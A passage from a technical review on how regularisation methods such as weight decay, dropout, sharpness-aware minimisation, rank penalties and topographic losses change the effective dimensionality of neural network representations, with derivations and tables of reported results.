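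An adequate sentence for reporting a measurement, with invented numbers, would be: "For 512 average-pooled activations after the last ReLU, centred over 10,000 test images from all classes, the participation ratio was 31 with the penalty and 47 without it, averaged over ten training runs each." The control's value belongs in the same sentence because a participation ratio of 31 is neither high nor low by itself. Publishing the two eigenspectra as well would add about a thousand numbers and let readers compute any of the linear measures, including those that the penalty raises.

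## Weight decay, dropout, training noise and rank penalties

Weight decay and dropout are two of the oldest regularisers still in common use. Engineers use them to improve accuracy on new inputs, but both also lower dimensionality, even though neither formula includes a term for it.

Weight decay adds a constant λ times the sum of all squared weights to the loss. At every training step, dropout sets each activation to zero with probability *p* and scales up the others to keep the average the same.

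### Sweeps of weight decay and dropout

Brown and colleagues trained ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes. They tried 25 strengths of weight decay and, separately, dropout probabilities from 0.05 to 0.8. After 200 passes through the training data, they used TwoNN to estimate the intrinsic dimension of the activations for held-out images. On both data sets, the last hidden layer's dimension was lower when either kind of regularisation was stronger. Smaller activations can't explain this, because TwoNN depends only on ratios of distances.

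Dimension peaks in the early layers of these networks. Once regularisation passed the strength that gave the best accuracy on held-out images, this peak dropped quickly, and accuracy dropped too. The most accurate networks had a high peak and a low last-layer dimension. Brown and colleagues suggest that excessive regularisation prevents the early layers from extracting enough features. That is plausible, but strong regularisation could also lower the peak and harm accuracy through separate mechanisms.

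They also studied grokking, in which a network fits its training examples perfectly and only much later, often suddenly, becomes accurate on new ones. Sixteen small transformers (the architecture behind most language models) learned to divide numbers modulo 97. The dimension of a model's last layer dropped when the model grokked. The lowest dimension each model reached averaged 8.53 for models that grokked and 16.16 for those that did not within 40,000 steps. The models differed in both weight decay and the amount of training data, so this gap doesn't isolate the effect of weight decay.

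### Why weight decay favours low-rank weights

The singular values of a weight matrix measure how much it stretches its inputs along different directions, and its rank is the number of nonzero singular values. Weight decay penalizes the sum of the squared weights, which equals the sum of the squared singular values. For a single matrix, lower rank does not by itself reduce this penalty. Singular values of 1 and 1 give a penalty of 2, and so do √2 and 0.

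Weight decay starts to favor low rank when layers are stacked. If two linear layers together compute a matrix with singular values s₁, s₂ and so on, the smallest total of squared weights that can produce it is 2(s₁ + s₂ + …). Singular values of 1 and 1 therefore require a total of at least 4, while √2 and 0 require only about 2.83.

Galanti, Gupte and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization*, prove that training itself adds another push towards low rank. Networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, on a small batch of examples and moves the weights a little the other way. For a fully connected layer, the proof runs as follows:

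1. The gradient from one example is a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers, which is a matrix of rank 1.
2. The gradient from a batch of *B* examples therefore has rank at most *B*.
3. Each step multiplies the old weights by 1 − 2μλ, where μ is the learning rate (the step size), and then subtracts the new gradient.
4. After *n* steps, the old weights have shrunk by a factor of (1 − 2μλ)ⁿ. The rest of the matrix is a sum of *n* recent gradients, with rank at most *nB*.

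If *n* is large enough, the old part is negligible. Once the size of the weight matrix has settled down, the matrix, scaled to size 1, lies within a distance ε of some matrix whose rank is at most

B ln(2/ε) / (2μλ)

For a convolutional layer, the bound is multiplied by the number of image patches the filters cover. The theorem holds for any data, and the bound does not grow with the width of the network.

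The bound is very loose, though. Galanti and colleagues trained a network with layers of 10,000 units, using *B* = 6, μ = 0.1 and λ = 0.008. With ε = 0.3, the bound is about 7,100, which is below the width. With a more typical batch of 128, λ = 0.0005 and ε = 0.1, it is about 3.8 million, which is too large to rule anything out. The proof is more useful for predicting that smaller batches, higher learning rates and stronger weight decay lower the rank.

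These predictions held in ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and in several other architectures. Networks trained with smaller batches had lower rank and somewhat better test accuracy, though Galanti and colleagues call the effect on generalisation marginal. Without weight decay, batch size hardly affected the rank, as the proof implies. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports the same relation between weight decay and rank. Moderate weight decay could improve performance, but too much made the weights collapse towards zero.

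### When low-rank weights give low-dimensional activations

Galanti and colleagues' theorem is about weights, and even when the weights have low rank, a ReLU can increase the number of dimensions the activations occupy. Sanyal and colleagues forced one layer's weighted sums to have rank 100 and found that the activations had full rank after the nonlinearity.

However, the first 100 singular values still explained 94% of the variance. After the ReLU, the representation was no longer strictly low-rank, but most of its variance remained in a small subspace, and the other 6% would barely affect a measure such as the participation ratio. Low-rank weights therefore make low effective dimensionality after a ReLU likely, but not certain.

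Trained matrices are only approximately low-rank, and a direction that the matrix shrinks by a factor of 100 can contribute as much to the output's variation as one it doesn't shrink, if the inputs vary 100 times as much along it. In a ResNet, a skip connection adds a block's input to its output, so the sum can have as many dimensions as the input even if every matrix inside the block has low rank.

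### Dropout and redundant units

Dropout lowers dimensionality by a different route, which is easiest to see in a single output that adds up hidden activations hⱼ with weights wⱼ. Averaged over the random deletions, the squared error becomes

(ordinary squared error) + p/(1 − p) × Σ wⱼ²hⱼ²

Suppose the output should be 1 and *p* is 0.5, so p/(1 − p) is 1. If one unit supplies the whole output, the extra term is 1. If ten identical units supply 0.1 each, the extra term is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. Dropout therefore favours spreading the same information over many units. Units that carry the same information vary together, so the layer has fewer effective dimensions than it would if each unit carried something different.

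Dropout strongly favours ten copies over one active unit with nine silent ones, even though the participation ratio is 1 in both cases.

### Noise in gradient descent

A gradient computed on one batch differs from the gradient over the full training set, so SGD moves the weights partly at random. Recanatesi, Advani and colleagues (2019) argue in *Dimensionality compression and expansion in Deep Neural Networks* that this noise acts as a penalty on unnecessary directions in the representation.

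They consider a network with one hidden layer and simplify the noise to independent Gaussian noise of variance σ² on the readout weights, which connect the hidden layer to the outputs. Let *h* be the hidden activations, *w* the weights into one output and *y* its target. Averaged over the noise, the squared error is

(y − w·h)² + σ²|h|²

The second term appears because each weight's noise is multiplied by an activation, so larger activations amplify the noise. Summed over the training examples, this term penalises the total size of the activations.

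Such a penalty on its own would shrink all directions alike and leave the effective dimensionality unchanged. It lowers the dimensionality when combined with the task loss, which preserves only the directions that the output uses. Suppose the hidden layer has two directions, with activations *a* and *b*, and the output depends only on *a*, with weight 1. The loss is (y − a)² + σ²(a² + b²), which is smallest when a = y/(1 + σ²) and b = 0. With σ = 0.1, *a* keeps 99% of the value it would have without noise. In a linear network, every direction that the readout does not use shrinks to zero, which leaves at most as many directions as there are outputs.

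Hard tasks tend to raise dimensionality. If no linear boundary can separate the classes in the input, the hidden layer has to add dimensions to separate them, and it will do so when the reduction in task error exceeds the penalty. ReLUs also keep dimensionality higher than linear units do, because activations that cannot be negative may need a component that the readout ignores.

Recanatesi and colleagues measured the intrinsic dimension of each class in a convolutional network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, and in a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. In both networks, the dimension rose in the early layers and fell in the later ones. It was on the order of ten, while each layer had thousands of units. Doubling the width of the Fashion-MNIST network's intermediate layers changed the dimension only slightly, which suggests that it depends more on the task and the training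 method than on the number of units.

Experiments tested the noise argument on a seven-layer network with 200 units per layer. Adding random noise to the weights during training made the dimension fall more steeply from layer to layer, and so did smaller batches, which make SGD noisier.

The first result supports the argument for added noise, but the noise in SGD is different. It is correlated between weights, and it fades as the network comes to fit every training example, because the individual gradients then approach zero. The batch-size result is closer to ordinary training but has two possible explanations, since Galanti and colleagues predict the same effect from the rank of the gradients. Only their mechanism needs weight decay, so repeating the batch-size test without it would help distinguish the two.

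### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for weights at which the loss stays low when the weights are disturbed. At each step, it computes the gradient, moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and computes a second gradient there. It then returns to the original weights and updates them with the second gradient.

Andriushchenko, Bahri and colleagues (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Leads to Low-Rank Features*, measured the number of principal components needed to explain 99% of a layer's variance. They compared five pairs of published networks that others had trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, with and without SAM. The number was lower with SAM in 14 of 15 comparisons. Two of the pairs, a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) and a network without attention layers (Mixer-B/16), include the exception:

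| Position in the network | ViT-B/16, standard | ViT-B/16, SAM | Mixer-B/16, standard | Mixer-B/16, SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After half the blocks | 412 | 346 | 425 | 369 |
| After three quarters | 467 | 426 | 301 | 477 |
| Last block | 680 | 617 | 695 | 620 |

A small network with 100 hidden ReLU units shows how this can happen. SAM reduced the number of components from 19 to 4 (using a threshold of 99.99%). At the largest ρ, only 10 of the 100 units were active for any training example. The overall size of the weights grew, so SAM was not acting as weight decay.

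SAM's objective explains the silent units. To a first approximation, SAM minimises the loss plus ρ times the length of the gradient. The gradient for the readout weights is proportional to the hidden activations, so shrinking the activations is one way to shorten it. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that every SAM update contains a component that lowers the weighted sum of inputs to each active unit. Once that sum is negative for every training example, the ReLU outputs zero on all of them and the unit stops contributing.

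In larger networks, this is only part of the explanation. In the last block of a ResNet-18 trained with strong SAM, 77% of the ReLUs were active, compared with 100% in the control. In a vision transformer, the number of active units didn't fall, and the lower dimensionality came mainly from the attention layers.

Silent units also don't necessarily lower the dimensionality. Sanyal and colleagues found a layer in which 39% of the activations were zero, but explaining 99% of the variance still took more than 1,000 singular values. If different units are zero for different inputs, the activations can still spread over many directions. SAM lowers the dimensionality of the small network because it silences the same units for every input.

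Two pieces of evidence suggest that the low rank doesn't improve generalisation. In ResNet-18 classifiers, dimensionality kept falling as ρ increased, while test error first fell and then rose. The more direct evidence comes from a test in which Andriushchenko and colleagues fine-tuned a vision transformer and BERT, a language model, to match photographs with their captions. SAM reduced retrieval error by 4.7 percentage points for images and 3.0 for text, and it also lowered the dimensionality of both models' outputs.

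Andriushchenko and colleagues then imposed low rank without SAM, by writing the last weight matrix of each model as a product of two narrow matrices. Image retrieval error fell from 23.3% to 22.7%, but text retrieval error rose from 22.2% to 22.9%. They conclude that low rank is a useful side effect of SAM, since it makes features more efficient to store and search, but not the source of its better generalisation. The test constrained only the last layer, so it does not rule out a benefit from low rank elsewhere in the network. Claims about robustness need this kind of comparison, which tests low rank separately from the training method that produced it.

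### A penalty written on the representation

The methods described so far lower dimensionality as a by-product. Sanyal and colleagues aim to lower it directly, by making the activations of a chosen layer lie close to a subspace of dimension at most *r*.

Lowering the rank of the activations directly, by keeping only the *r* largest singular values of the activation matrix, is hard to do during training. Doing this for the whole training set at every step takes far too much computation. Doing it batch by batch doesn't work, because each batch could have low rank in a different subspace while the full set of activations had high rank. It is also unclear how to turn the truncated activations into an update of the weights that produced them.

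Sanyal and colleagues get around these problems with an auxiliary matrix *W*, which they keep at rank *r*, and an offset *b*. For each activation vector *a*, they add a reconstruction loss:

|Wᵀ(a + b) − (a + b)|²

This is zero only if multiplying by Wᵀ leaves the shifted vector unchanged, so the vector must lie in the subspace that *W* can reproduce. Because all batches share the same *W*, training pulls their vectors towards the same subspace. Training adjusts *W* and the network together, and every ten steps the algorithm replaces *W* with a rank-*r* approximation. *W* is not needed after training.

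A network can lower the reconstruction loss simply by shrinking *a* and *b*. Halving both divides the loss by four without changing the shape of the cloud of activations, and setting both to zero makes it zero. Sanyal and colleagues saw networks do this in practice, so they added a norm term, |1 − |a||, which is smallest when each activation vector has length 1.

In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the penalty removed nearly all the variance outside a small subspace in the last hidden layer. But the control's effective rank there was already about 10, so there was not much to remove. The contrast was clearer at an earlier point in the network with 16,384 activations, where only the model penalized at that point had a reasonably low-rank representation.

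The norm term makes the robustness results for these networks harder to interpret, because it controls the length of every activation vector, and that length affects how strongly a disturbance of a given size changes the representation. A network trained with the norm term alone would be a useful second control.

### Two penalties from 2026

Patel, Bukkapatnam and Batra, in *Learning Compact Representations via Intrinsic Dimension Regularization*, penalise the effective rank directly, computing it from singular values. Uniformly shrinking the activations does not lower the effective rank, so it does not reduce the penalty. Their penalty, IDRR, also discourages an effective rank that is too low.

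On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a network with dropout alone reached 96.6% accuracy with an effective rank of 39.7. Adding IDRR lowered the effective rank to 12.6, with 96.5% accuracy. A convolutional network with both IDRR and dropout reached 99.2% accuracy with an effective rank of 15.7, compared with 32.0 for dropout alone. Over four data sets, the effective rank fell by between 68% and 81%. Patel and colleagues also derive generalisation bounds that improve as the effective rank falls, but test accuracy stayed the same. The experiments show that these networks had more dimensions than they needed, at least on easy tasks, but don't show that removing the extra ones helps.

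*How to Tame Grokking* (Kazanskii, 2026) penalises the sum of the eigenvalues of a hidden layer's covariance matrix beyond the first *d*\*, and uses the participation ratio only for measurement. Like Sanyal and colleagues' reconstruction loss, this sum falls when all the activations shrink, so a network could lower the penalty without lowering its dimensionality. Kazanskii adds no norm term, but the networks use layer normalisation, which makes this harder by rescaling activations to a standard size.

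The networks learned addition modulo 97, division modulo 97, and the composition of permutations of five objects. They trained on 30% of all possible examples and were scored on the rest. The penalty started after an initial period without it and then ramped up gradually. For the best settings, the average number of steps before a network grokked was:

| Task | Ordinary network | With penalty | Transformer | With penalty |
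|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 362,100 | 6,900 | 66,400 | 33,000 |
| Division | 330,900 | 8,400 | 89,400 | 48,700 |
| Permutations | 300,200 | 12,800 | 72,600 | 48,900 |

The 52-fold gain for addition in ordinary networks is too large to be luck. The averages for ordinary networks without the penalty are also understated for addition and permutations, because one of the five addition runs and two of the five permutation runs did not grok within the 500,000-step limit, and Kazanskii counted them as 500,000.

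The transformer results are much weaker. Kazanskii chose the best settings using the same test examples used to compute the scores. For permutations, the same nominal settings appear in three sweeps, with averages of 68,000, 48,900 and 93,600 steps. The reported improvement from 72,600 to 48,900 is therefore within the variation between repeats.

It is less clear whether lower dimensionality causes the speed-up. Kazanskii found that dimensionality always fell before a network grokked, and that the penalty made both happen earlier. But in the ordinary networks trained on addition without the penalty, the participation ratio of the deepest layer had halved by about 15,000 to 25,000 steps, and the networks didn't grok until about 250,000 to 500,000 steps. A fall of that size was therefore not enough to make them grok. The choice of *d*\* also made surprisingly little difference. In layers of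 128 units, networks grokked after an average of 7,000 steps whether the penalty applied beyond 16 directions or beyond 64, but took 17,000 with the much stricter limit of 2. Kazanskii takes this to mean that suppressing excess directions matters more than reaching an exact number. It could equally mean that the penalty helps by disrupting the memorised solution in some other way.

These are small networks on artificial tasks, and Kazanskii leaves open whether the method works for language or vision. Faster generalisation also differs from robustness to damage.

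### Penalties that aim for more dimensions

Some regularisers raise effective dimensionality and still produce useful networks. Barlow Twins, a 2021 method for training image networks without labels, trains a network to give similar outputs for two distorted versions of each image. A network could do this by giving the same output for every image, or by making all its output units identical. To prevent this, the method penalises the squared correlation between each pair of different output units.

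This penalty has a close connection to the participation ratio. If *m* units all have variance 1, and rᵢⱼ is the correlation between units *i* and *j*, then

PR = m² / (m + Σ rᵢⱼ²)

where the sum runs over all pairs of different units, counting each pair in both orders. Pushing the correlations to zero raises the participation ratio to its maximum, *m*. Barlow Twins computes the correlations between the outputs for the two distorted versions, so the formula applies exactly only when those outputs agree. The method also applies the penalty to the outputs of an extra network that users discard after training, so the representation they keep need not be spread as evenly.

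In Andriushchenko and colleagues' experiments on matching photographs with captions, SAM lowered dimensionality and improved retrieval. They acknowledge a reason to expect low dimensionality to do harm here, which is that networks trained by comparing examples need to avoid collapse. Their explanation is that the remaining dimensions were still enough for the task, which fits with the finding that IDRR did little harm on handwritten digits. A network can lose many dimensions without harm if it has more than it needs, and how many it needs depends on the task.

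## Penalties that make neighbouring units alike

Barlow Twins raises the participation ratio by pushing the correlations between units towards zero. Topographic penalties do the opposite by making neighbouring units on a grid more alike. They imitate the brain, where nearby neurons often respond to similar things. The grid only determines which units are neighbours in the penalty, and doesn't change how the trained network computes its output.

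### What each penalty rewards

Truong and Hasson described two penalties in 2025 and tested them again in a revised paper, *Beyond topography* (2026), with partly different results. Both penalties act on a single layer near the output, whose 121 units sit on an 11 × 11 grid. The weight-similarity penalty is

average over neighbouring units of |wᵢ − wⱼ|

where wᵢ is the list of weights into unit *i*. A unit has up to eight neighbours, including the diagonal ones. The activation-similarity penalty compares the units' responses instead:

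average over neighbouring units of (1 − rᵢⱼ)

where rᵢⱼ is the correlation between the two units' activations over the images in a training batch. Both penalties are local, which means that they contain no term for units further apart.

Poli, Dupoux and Riad (2022), in *Introducing topography in convolutional neural networks*, use a global penalty, with a term for every pair of channels in a convolutional layer:

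average over all pairs of (Sᵢⱼ − 1/(dᵢⱼ + 1))²

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance on the grid, and Sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity of the two lists of activations, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The target similarity is 0.5 for units side by side and 0.09 for units ten steps apart. The penalty therefore discourages both similarity between distant units and exact matches between neighbours.

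Deb, Deb and Ratan Murty (2025) introduce a fourth penalty, TopoLoss, in *TopoNets*. Each input to a layer has one weight to every unit, so once the units are on a grid, these weights form a small picture. TopoLoss shrinks each picture by a factor of three in both directions, enlarges it again to get a blurred copy, and computes the cosine similarity between the picture and the copy. Training then minimises

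task loss − τ × (average cosine similarity)

where τ sets the strength. The simplest blur replaces each 3 × 3 block of weights with its average. If the nine weights in each block are equal, blurring changes nothing and the cosine similarity is 1. If all the weights are independent random numbers with mean zero, it is about 1/3.

Multiplying all the weights by the same number changes the weight-similarity penalty but not TopoLoss. As with the rescaled ReLU unit earlier, a network can lower the weight-similarity penalty without changing its output by shrinking a layer's incoming weights and enlarging its outgoing ones. The penalty therefore favours small incoming and large outgoing weights as well as similar neighbours, which could affect any test that adds noise to the outgoing weights. Truong and Hasson note that their results may not carry over to the version used by Lu and colleagues (2025),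 which uses cosine similarity and so ignores differences in size.

Other topographic networks use different methods. According to Truong and Hasson, Margalit and colleagues (2024) placed units close together if they had similar activations in an already trained network, then trained a network with those positions fixed. Qian and colleagues (2026) mixed each filter's output with those of its neighbours, without a similarity penalty. Both groups reported lower effective dimensionality.

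### Why similar units occupy fewer dimensions

For units with equal variance, the participation ratio depends only on the squared correlations between them. If each pair among *n* units has the same correlation ρ, it is

PR = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ²)

One eigenvalue is 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ, for the direction in which all the units rise and fall together, and the other *n* − 1 eigenvalues are 1 − ρ. For 121 units, a correlation of 0.1 gives a participation ratio of 55, 0.3 gives about 10, and 0.5 gives about 4. In a large layer the participation ratio is close to 1/ρ², so even modest correlations remove most of the dimensions.

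Penalties on weights have a similar effect because units with similar incoming weights compute similar sums. If the layer's inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the correlation between two units' weighted sums equals the cosine similarity of their weights. For other inputs, nearly equal weights still give nearly equal sums, because the variance of the difference between the sums is at most |wᵢ − wⱼ|² times the largest eigenvalue of the inputs' covariance matrix.

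A local penalty, however, applies to only 420 of the 7,260 pairs of units on an 11 × 11 grid. If those pairs had a correlation of 0.25 and all the others had none, the participation ratio would be 84, compared with 14 if every pair had a correlation of 0.25. But when neighbours are strongly correlated, units further apart are correlated too, and these more distant pairs are far more numerous. For example, if units A and B have a correlation of 0.9, and so do B and C, then A and C must have a correlation of at least 0.62.

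The global penalty sets a target cosine similarity for every pair of units, so it implies a participation ratio. If the units on an 11 × 11 grid had equal variance and their correlations matched all the targets, the participation ratio would be about 20. This is only a rough guide, because cosine similarity equals correlation only when the activations average zero.

Units in a trained control network are already correlated. If a ten-class classifier has 121 units and a participation ratio of nine, the typical correlation between its units must be about 0.32 in absolute value. Negative correlations lower the participation ratio as much as positive ones of the same size, so a penalty that changes a correlation from −0.5 to 0 raises the ratio. A topographic penalty therefore lowers dimensionality only if it adds more squared correlation than it removes.

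### Measurements in TopoNets

Deb and colleagues trained two kinds of image network and two small language models with TopoLoss at various strengths, along with a control for each. They computed participation ratios as follows:

| Network | Training data | Strengths (τ) | Inputs for the measurement | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 0.5, 1, 5, 10, 20, 50 | 20,000 ImageNet images | All convolutional layers |
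| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 1, 30 | 20,000 ImageNet images | All convolutional layers |
| GPT-Neo-125M | Wikipedia | 1, 5, 10, 50 | 8,192 text samples | First feed-forward layer of each block |
| NanoGPT | 10 billion tokens of educational web text | 0.5, 1, 50 | 8,192 text samples | First feed-forward layer of each block |

Qian and colleagues had asked whether topographic networks have fewer dimensions merely because they perform worse. Deb and colleagues tested this by comparing dimensionality with both task performance and smoothness. They plotted the correlation between units against their distance on the grid, and defined smoothness as the difference between the highest and lowest values. In both image networks and language models, smoother networks had significantly lower dimensionality, but performance was not significantly related to dimensionality. They conclude that topography, not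 poor performance, lowers the dimensionality.

Smoothness and the participation ratio both depend on the correlations between units, so a network with highly correlated neighbours will tend to score high on smoothness and low on the participation ratio. But moving similar units of a trained network closer together on the grid would raise its smoothness without changing its participation ratio, so the lower dimensionality shows that TopoLoss did more than rearrange existing units.

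The evidence about performance is weaker. Each comparison involved only about ten networks, which is too few to rule out a moderate relation. Each also combined ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 networks, which may differ in dimensionality for reasons unrelated to TopoLoss.

### Measurements in small image classifiers

Truong and Hasson measured the participation ratio of their 121-unit layer on 10,000 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. In the 2025 paper, the ratio fell as the penalty grew stronger, and it fell faster with the weight-similarity penalty than with the activation-similarity penalty. At the weakest penalty, however, the topographic networks had a higher participation ratio than the control.

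Truong and Hasson suggest that a weak penalty organises the information differently. Weight similarity reduced the number of negative correlations between the incoming weights of neighbouring units, which could explain the rise in the participation ratio. This may not be the full explanation, because the ratio also rises when other changes spread the variance more evenly.

The 2026 paper confirms the fall for MNIST but not for CIFAR-10, where the participation ratio fell within each class but not overall. Networks with the weight-similarity penalty had a higher overall value than the control at two of the six strengths, and those with the activation-similarity penalty showed no steady decline. The within-class and overall results are compatible because the overall value mostly reflects how the class centres are arranged. A penalty can reduce the variation within classes while leaving the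 centres spread over as many directions as before.

This affects step 3 of the argument as well as step 1. Truong and Hasson point out that some of their networks were more robust than the control despite having higher overall dimensionality.

### Copies without a map

In the 2025 paper, the activation-similarity penalty unexpectedly left most pairs of units with a correlation near either 0 or 1. At the strongest setting on MNIST, 21% of all pairs were almost perfectly correlated, compared with 12% for weight similarity. With activation similarity, the grid showed stripes of high and low activations instead of a smooth map. Moran's I, a statistic that is positive when neighbours have similar values and zero when values are randomly placed, was negative.

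Truong and Hasson explain that a network can satisfy the local penalty by forming pairs of highly correlated units. If a unit is an exact copy of one of its eight neighbours and uncorrelated with the other seven, its average correlation is 1/8 and its average penalty is 7/8. A unit with a correlation of 1/8 with all eight neighbours gets the same penalty. The formula therefore does not favour a smooth map over isolated copies, and copying a few units may interfere less with the task than making every unit resemble all its neighbours.

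The global penalty treats these cases differently because it squares the difference between each pair's similarity and a target. For two units side by side, the target is 0.5, so an exact copy adds as much to the penalty as an unrelated neighbour. Two neighbours with similarities of 0.5 add nothing, while one copy and one unrelated neighbour add 0.25 each. When Truong and Hasson tried the global penalty on the same grid, it produced very different maps from the local penalty.

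But this explanation does not fully account for the 2025 results. At weak settings, neighbours trained with activation similarity were less correlated than those in the control, the opposite of what the formula rewards. In the 2026 paper, the same formula gives smooth maps with positive Moran's I, although many pairs are still almost perfectly correlated. The stripes may therefore have come from a detail of the original implementation. The near-identical units are the more reliable finding, since they appear in both versions.

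A smooth map and a striped one can have the same participation ratio, because shuffling the units on the grid doesn't change it. A layer made of a few groups of identical units can also have the same participation ratio as one in which all units are moderately correlated. Suppose 120 units form five groups of 24 identical units, with no correlation between groups. The participation ratio is 5. It is also 5 if all 120 units have a correlation of 0.44 with one another. The first layer carries exactly five independent signals, whereas the second varies in 120 directions, with 44% of the variance in one shared signal and 56% spread over the other 119 directions. Removing one unit from the first layer loses no information, because 23 copies remain, but removing one from the second may.

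### A participation ratio of 1 in a network that works

*Beyond topography* contains a more extreme example. Truong and Hasson took a ResNet-34 already trained on ImageNet, added a layer of 256 units on a 16 × 16 grid, and trained the whole network further on 100 classes of photographs. They trained five networks at each setting and measured the new layer's participation ratio in several ways:

| Network | Unadjusted | After subtracting each image's mean activation | After scaling each image's activations to length 1 |
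|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 52.9 | 52.3 | 51.6 |
| Activation similarity, λ = 0.3 | 1.03 | 2.2 | 49.2 |
| Activation similarity, λ = 1.0 | 1.01 | 1.6 | 44.3 |
| Weight similarity, λ = 0.3 | 38.1 | 37.3 | 37.2 |
| Weight similarity, λ = 1.0 | 21.2 | 20.4 | 21.2 |

Here λ is the strength of the penalty. The networks trained with activation similarity distinguished the 100 classes about as well as the control. This would be hard to do if the penalty had reduced the layer to a single dimension, as the unadjusted values suggest it did.

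Truong and Hasson's explanation is that one image-dependent factor scales the activations of all the units. The activations for an image *x* can be written as

a(x) = g(x) × (u + e(x))

where *u* is a fixed pattern over the units, *e(x)* is a small deviation from it, and *g(x)* is the overall size of the response. If *g* varies greatly between images, nearly all the variance lies along *u*, and the units are almost perfectly correlated. The penalty is then close to zero, even though *e* can still carry plenty of information about the image.

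Scaling every image's activations to the same length removes *g* and leaves the variation in *e*, so the participation ratio returns almost to the control's value. Subtracting each image's mean helps much less, because the entries of *u* differ from unit to unit and *g* still multiplies those differences. In a pilot test, Truong and Hasson fed the scaled activations to the already trained classifier, and accuracy fell by only about 2%. The classifier therefore relied mainly on the pattern of activations rather than their overall size.

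A few images with extremely large activations may account for most of the variation in *g*. Within single classes, the unadjusted participation ratio was 6.8 with activation similarity, almost the same as the control's 7.0. If *g* had varied strongly among the images of every class, the first ratio should have been close to 1 too. Truong and Hasson also sorted each unit's responses to 100 images into bins by size and computed the entropy. At λ = 1.0, it averaged about 0.15, compared with 3.95 in the control. An entropy of 0.15 would be expected if 97 or 98 of the images fell into one bin and the other two or three fell elsewhere.

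A few extreme images would be enough to satisfy the penalty. Suppose two units respond independently, with variance 1, to 127 images in a batch of 128, and both respond with 100 to the last one. Their correlation is 0.99, although they are unrelated on every other image. This explanation is uncertain, because a factor that differs mainly between classes would also explain the values within classes. In either case, two units with a correlation of 0.99 may not be interchangeable, and Truong and Hasson warn against choosing which units to prune from correlations alone.

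For the weight-similarity penalty, neither adjustment changed the participation ratio much, and the ratio within classes also fell, from 7.0 in the control to 3.8 at λ = 1.0. Truong and Hasson reasonably conclude that this penalty did compress the representation.

Units in the compressed layer were also active more often. In the control, a unit's output after the ReLU was zero for about 35% of images, and weight similarity reduced this to less than 18%. SAM instead lowered the dimensionality of a small network by silencing most of its units. A layer can thus lose dimensions because many units carry similar signals or because many carry none, and removing an active unit damages the network differently from removing a silent one.

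## What lower dimensionality costs in accuracy

For a classifier, the number of classes gives a rough idea of how many dimensions the last hidden layer needs.

### Why C classes occupy C − 1 dimensions

In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020), Papyan, Han and Donoho describe a pattern they call neural collapse, which appears when training continues after the network classifies every training image correctly. In the last hidden layer, the activations for images of the same class converge on their mean and become almost identical. The class means, measured from their common average, become equally long and form equal angles with one another.

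Three such means form an equilateral triangle, which fits in a plane, and four form a tetrahedron, which needs three dimensions. In general, the means of C classes form a simplex with C − 1 dimensions. *Understanding Imbalanced Semantic Segmentation Through Neural Collapse* (2023) notes that this is the furthest apart C vectors can be when the angles between them are all equal.

The participation ratio of the class means follows in two steps:

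1. Give each mean length 1, and let *c* be the cosine of the angle between any two. The centred means add up to zero, so the squared length of their sum, C + C(C − 1)c, is zero too. This gives c = −1/(C − 1).
2. The formula for units with equal correlations also works for classes with equal cosines. One eigenvalue is proportional to 1 + (C − 1)c, which is zero, and the other C − 1 are proportional to 1 − c. With C − 1 equal eigenvalues, the participation ratio is C − 1.

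The result is 9 for ten classes and 999 for ImageNet's thousand classes, if every class has the same number of images and no variation remains within classes.

Real classes are rarely equally spaced. CIFAR-10 has six kinds of animal and four kinds of vehicle, and a network may separate animals from vehicles more widely than cats from dogs. If half the variance lies along the animal–vehicle direction and the other eight directions share the rest equally, the participation ratio is 3.6. The class means still span nine dimensions, so a participation ratio below C − 1 does not show that the network has stopped distinguishing any classes.

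### What happens with fewer dimensions

Yadav (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, used PCA to keep only the highest-variance directions of the last hidden layer in three CIFAR-10 networks. Yadav then passed the reduced representations to each network's unchanged classifier.

| Network | Accuracy with all directions | Change with 9 directions | Change with 8 directions |
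|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 86.84% | −0.15 points | −2.79 points |
| ResNet-34 | 85.90% | −0.02 points | −2.08 points |
| DenseNet-121 | 88.37% | +0.03 points | −3.24 points |

The networks lost almost no accuracy when hundreds of directions were removed, as long as nine remained. Accuracy fell more with fewer than nine, as the C − 1 count predicts. With seven directions, the ResNet-18 lost about 5 points.

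These losses are small because ten class means can remain distinct in fewer than nine dimensions. If the missing direction had been the line joining two of the means, those means would have coincided, and guessing between the two classes would have lowered accuracy by about 9 points. A linear classifier can separate ten classes even in two dimensions if their means are equally spaced around a circle. But neighbouring means on a circle of radius 1 are only 0.62 apart, compared with 1.49 for a simplex of the same radius, so less variation within a class is enough to cause errors.

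*A Study of Neural Collapse Phenomenon* (2023) describes a generalised form of neural collapse, in which the classes spread as evenly as possible over a sphere but the angles between them need not be equal. One would expect this arrangement when a layer has too few dimensions for a simplex.

### What extra dimensions do for new tasks

Directions beyond the first C − 1 can carry information that is not in the training labels, such as the breed of a dog when the label is only "dog". If the layer collapsed completely, all dogs would have the same activations, and no later classifier could recover the breed from them. This would harm transfer learning, which reuses a trained network's representation for a new task.

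*Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) compares the encoder of a network trained on 100 ImageNet classes with the projector that follows it. It measures collapse by NC1, which is lower when features vary less within classes. The classifier's weights were trainable in one version and fixed in the simplex arrangement in the other.

| Classifier | Part of the network | NC1 | Error on the trained classes | Average error on eight other data sets |
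|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainable | Projector | 0.393 | 12.62% | 66.36% |
| Trainable | Encoder | 2.175 | 15.52% | 41.85% |
| Fixed | Projector | 0.088 | 13.56% | 84.37% |
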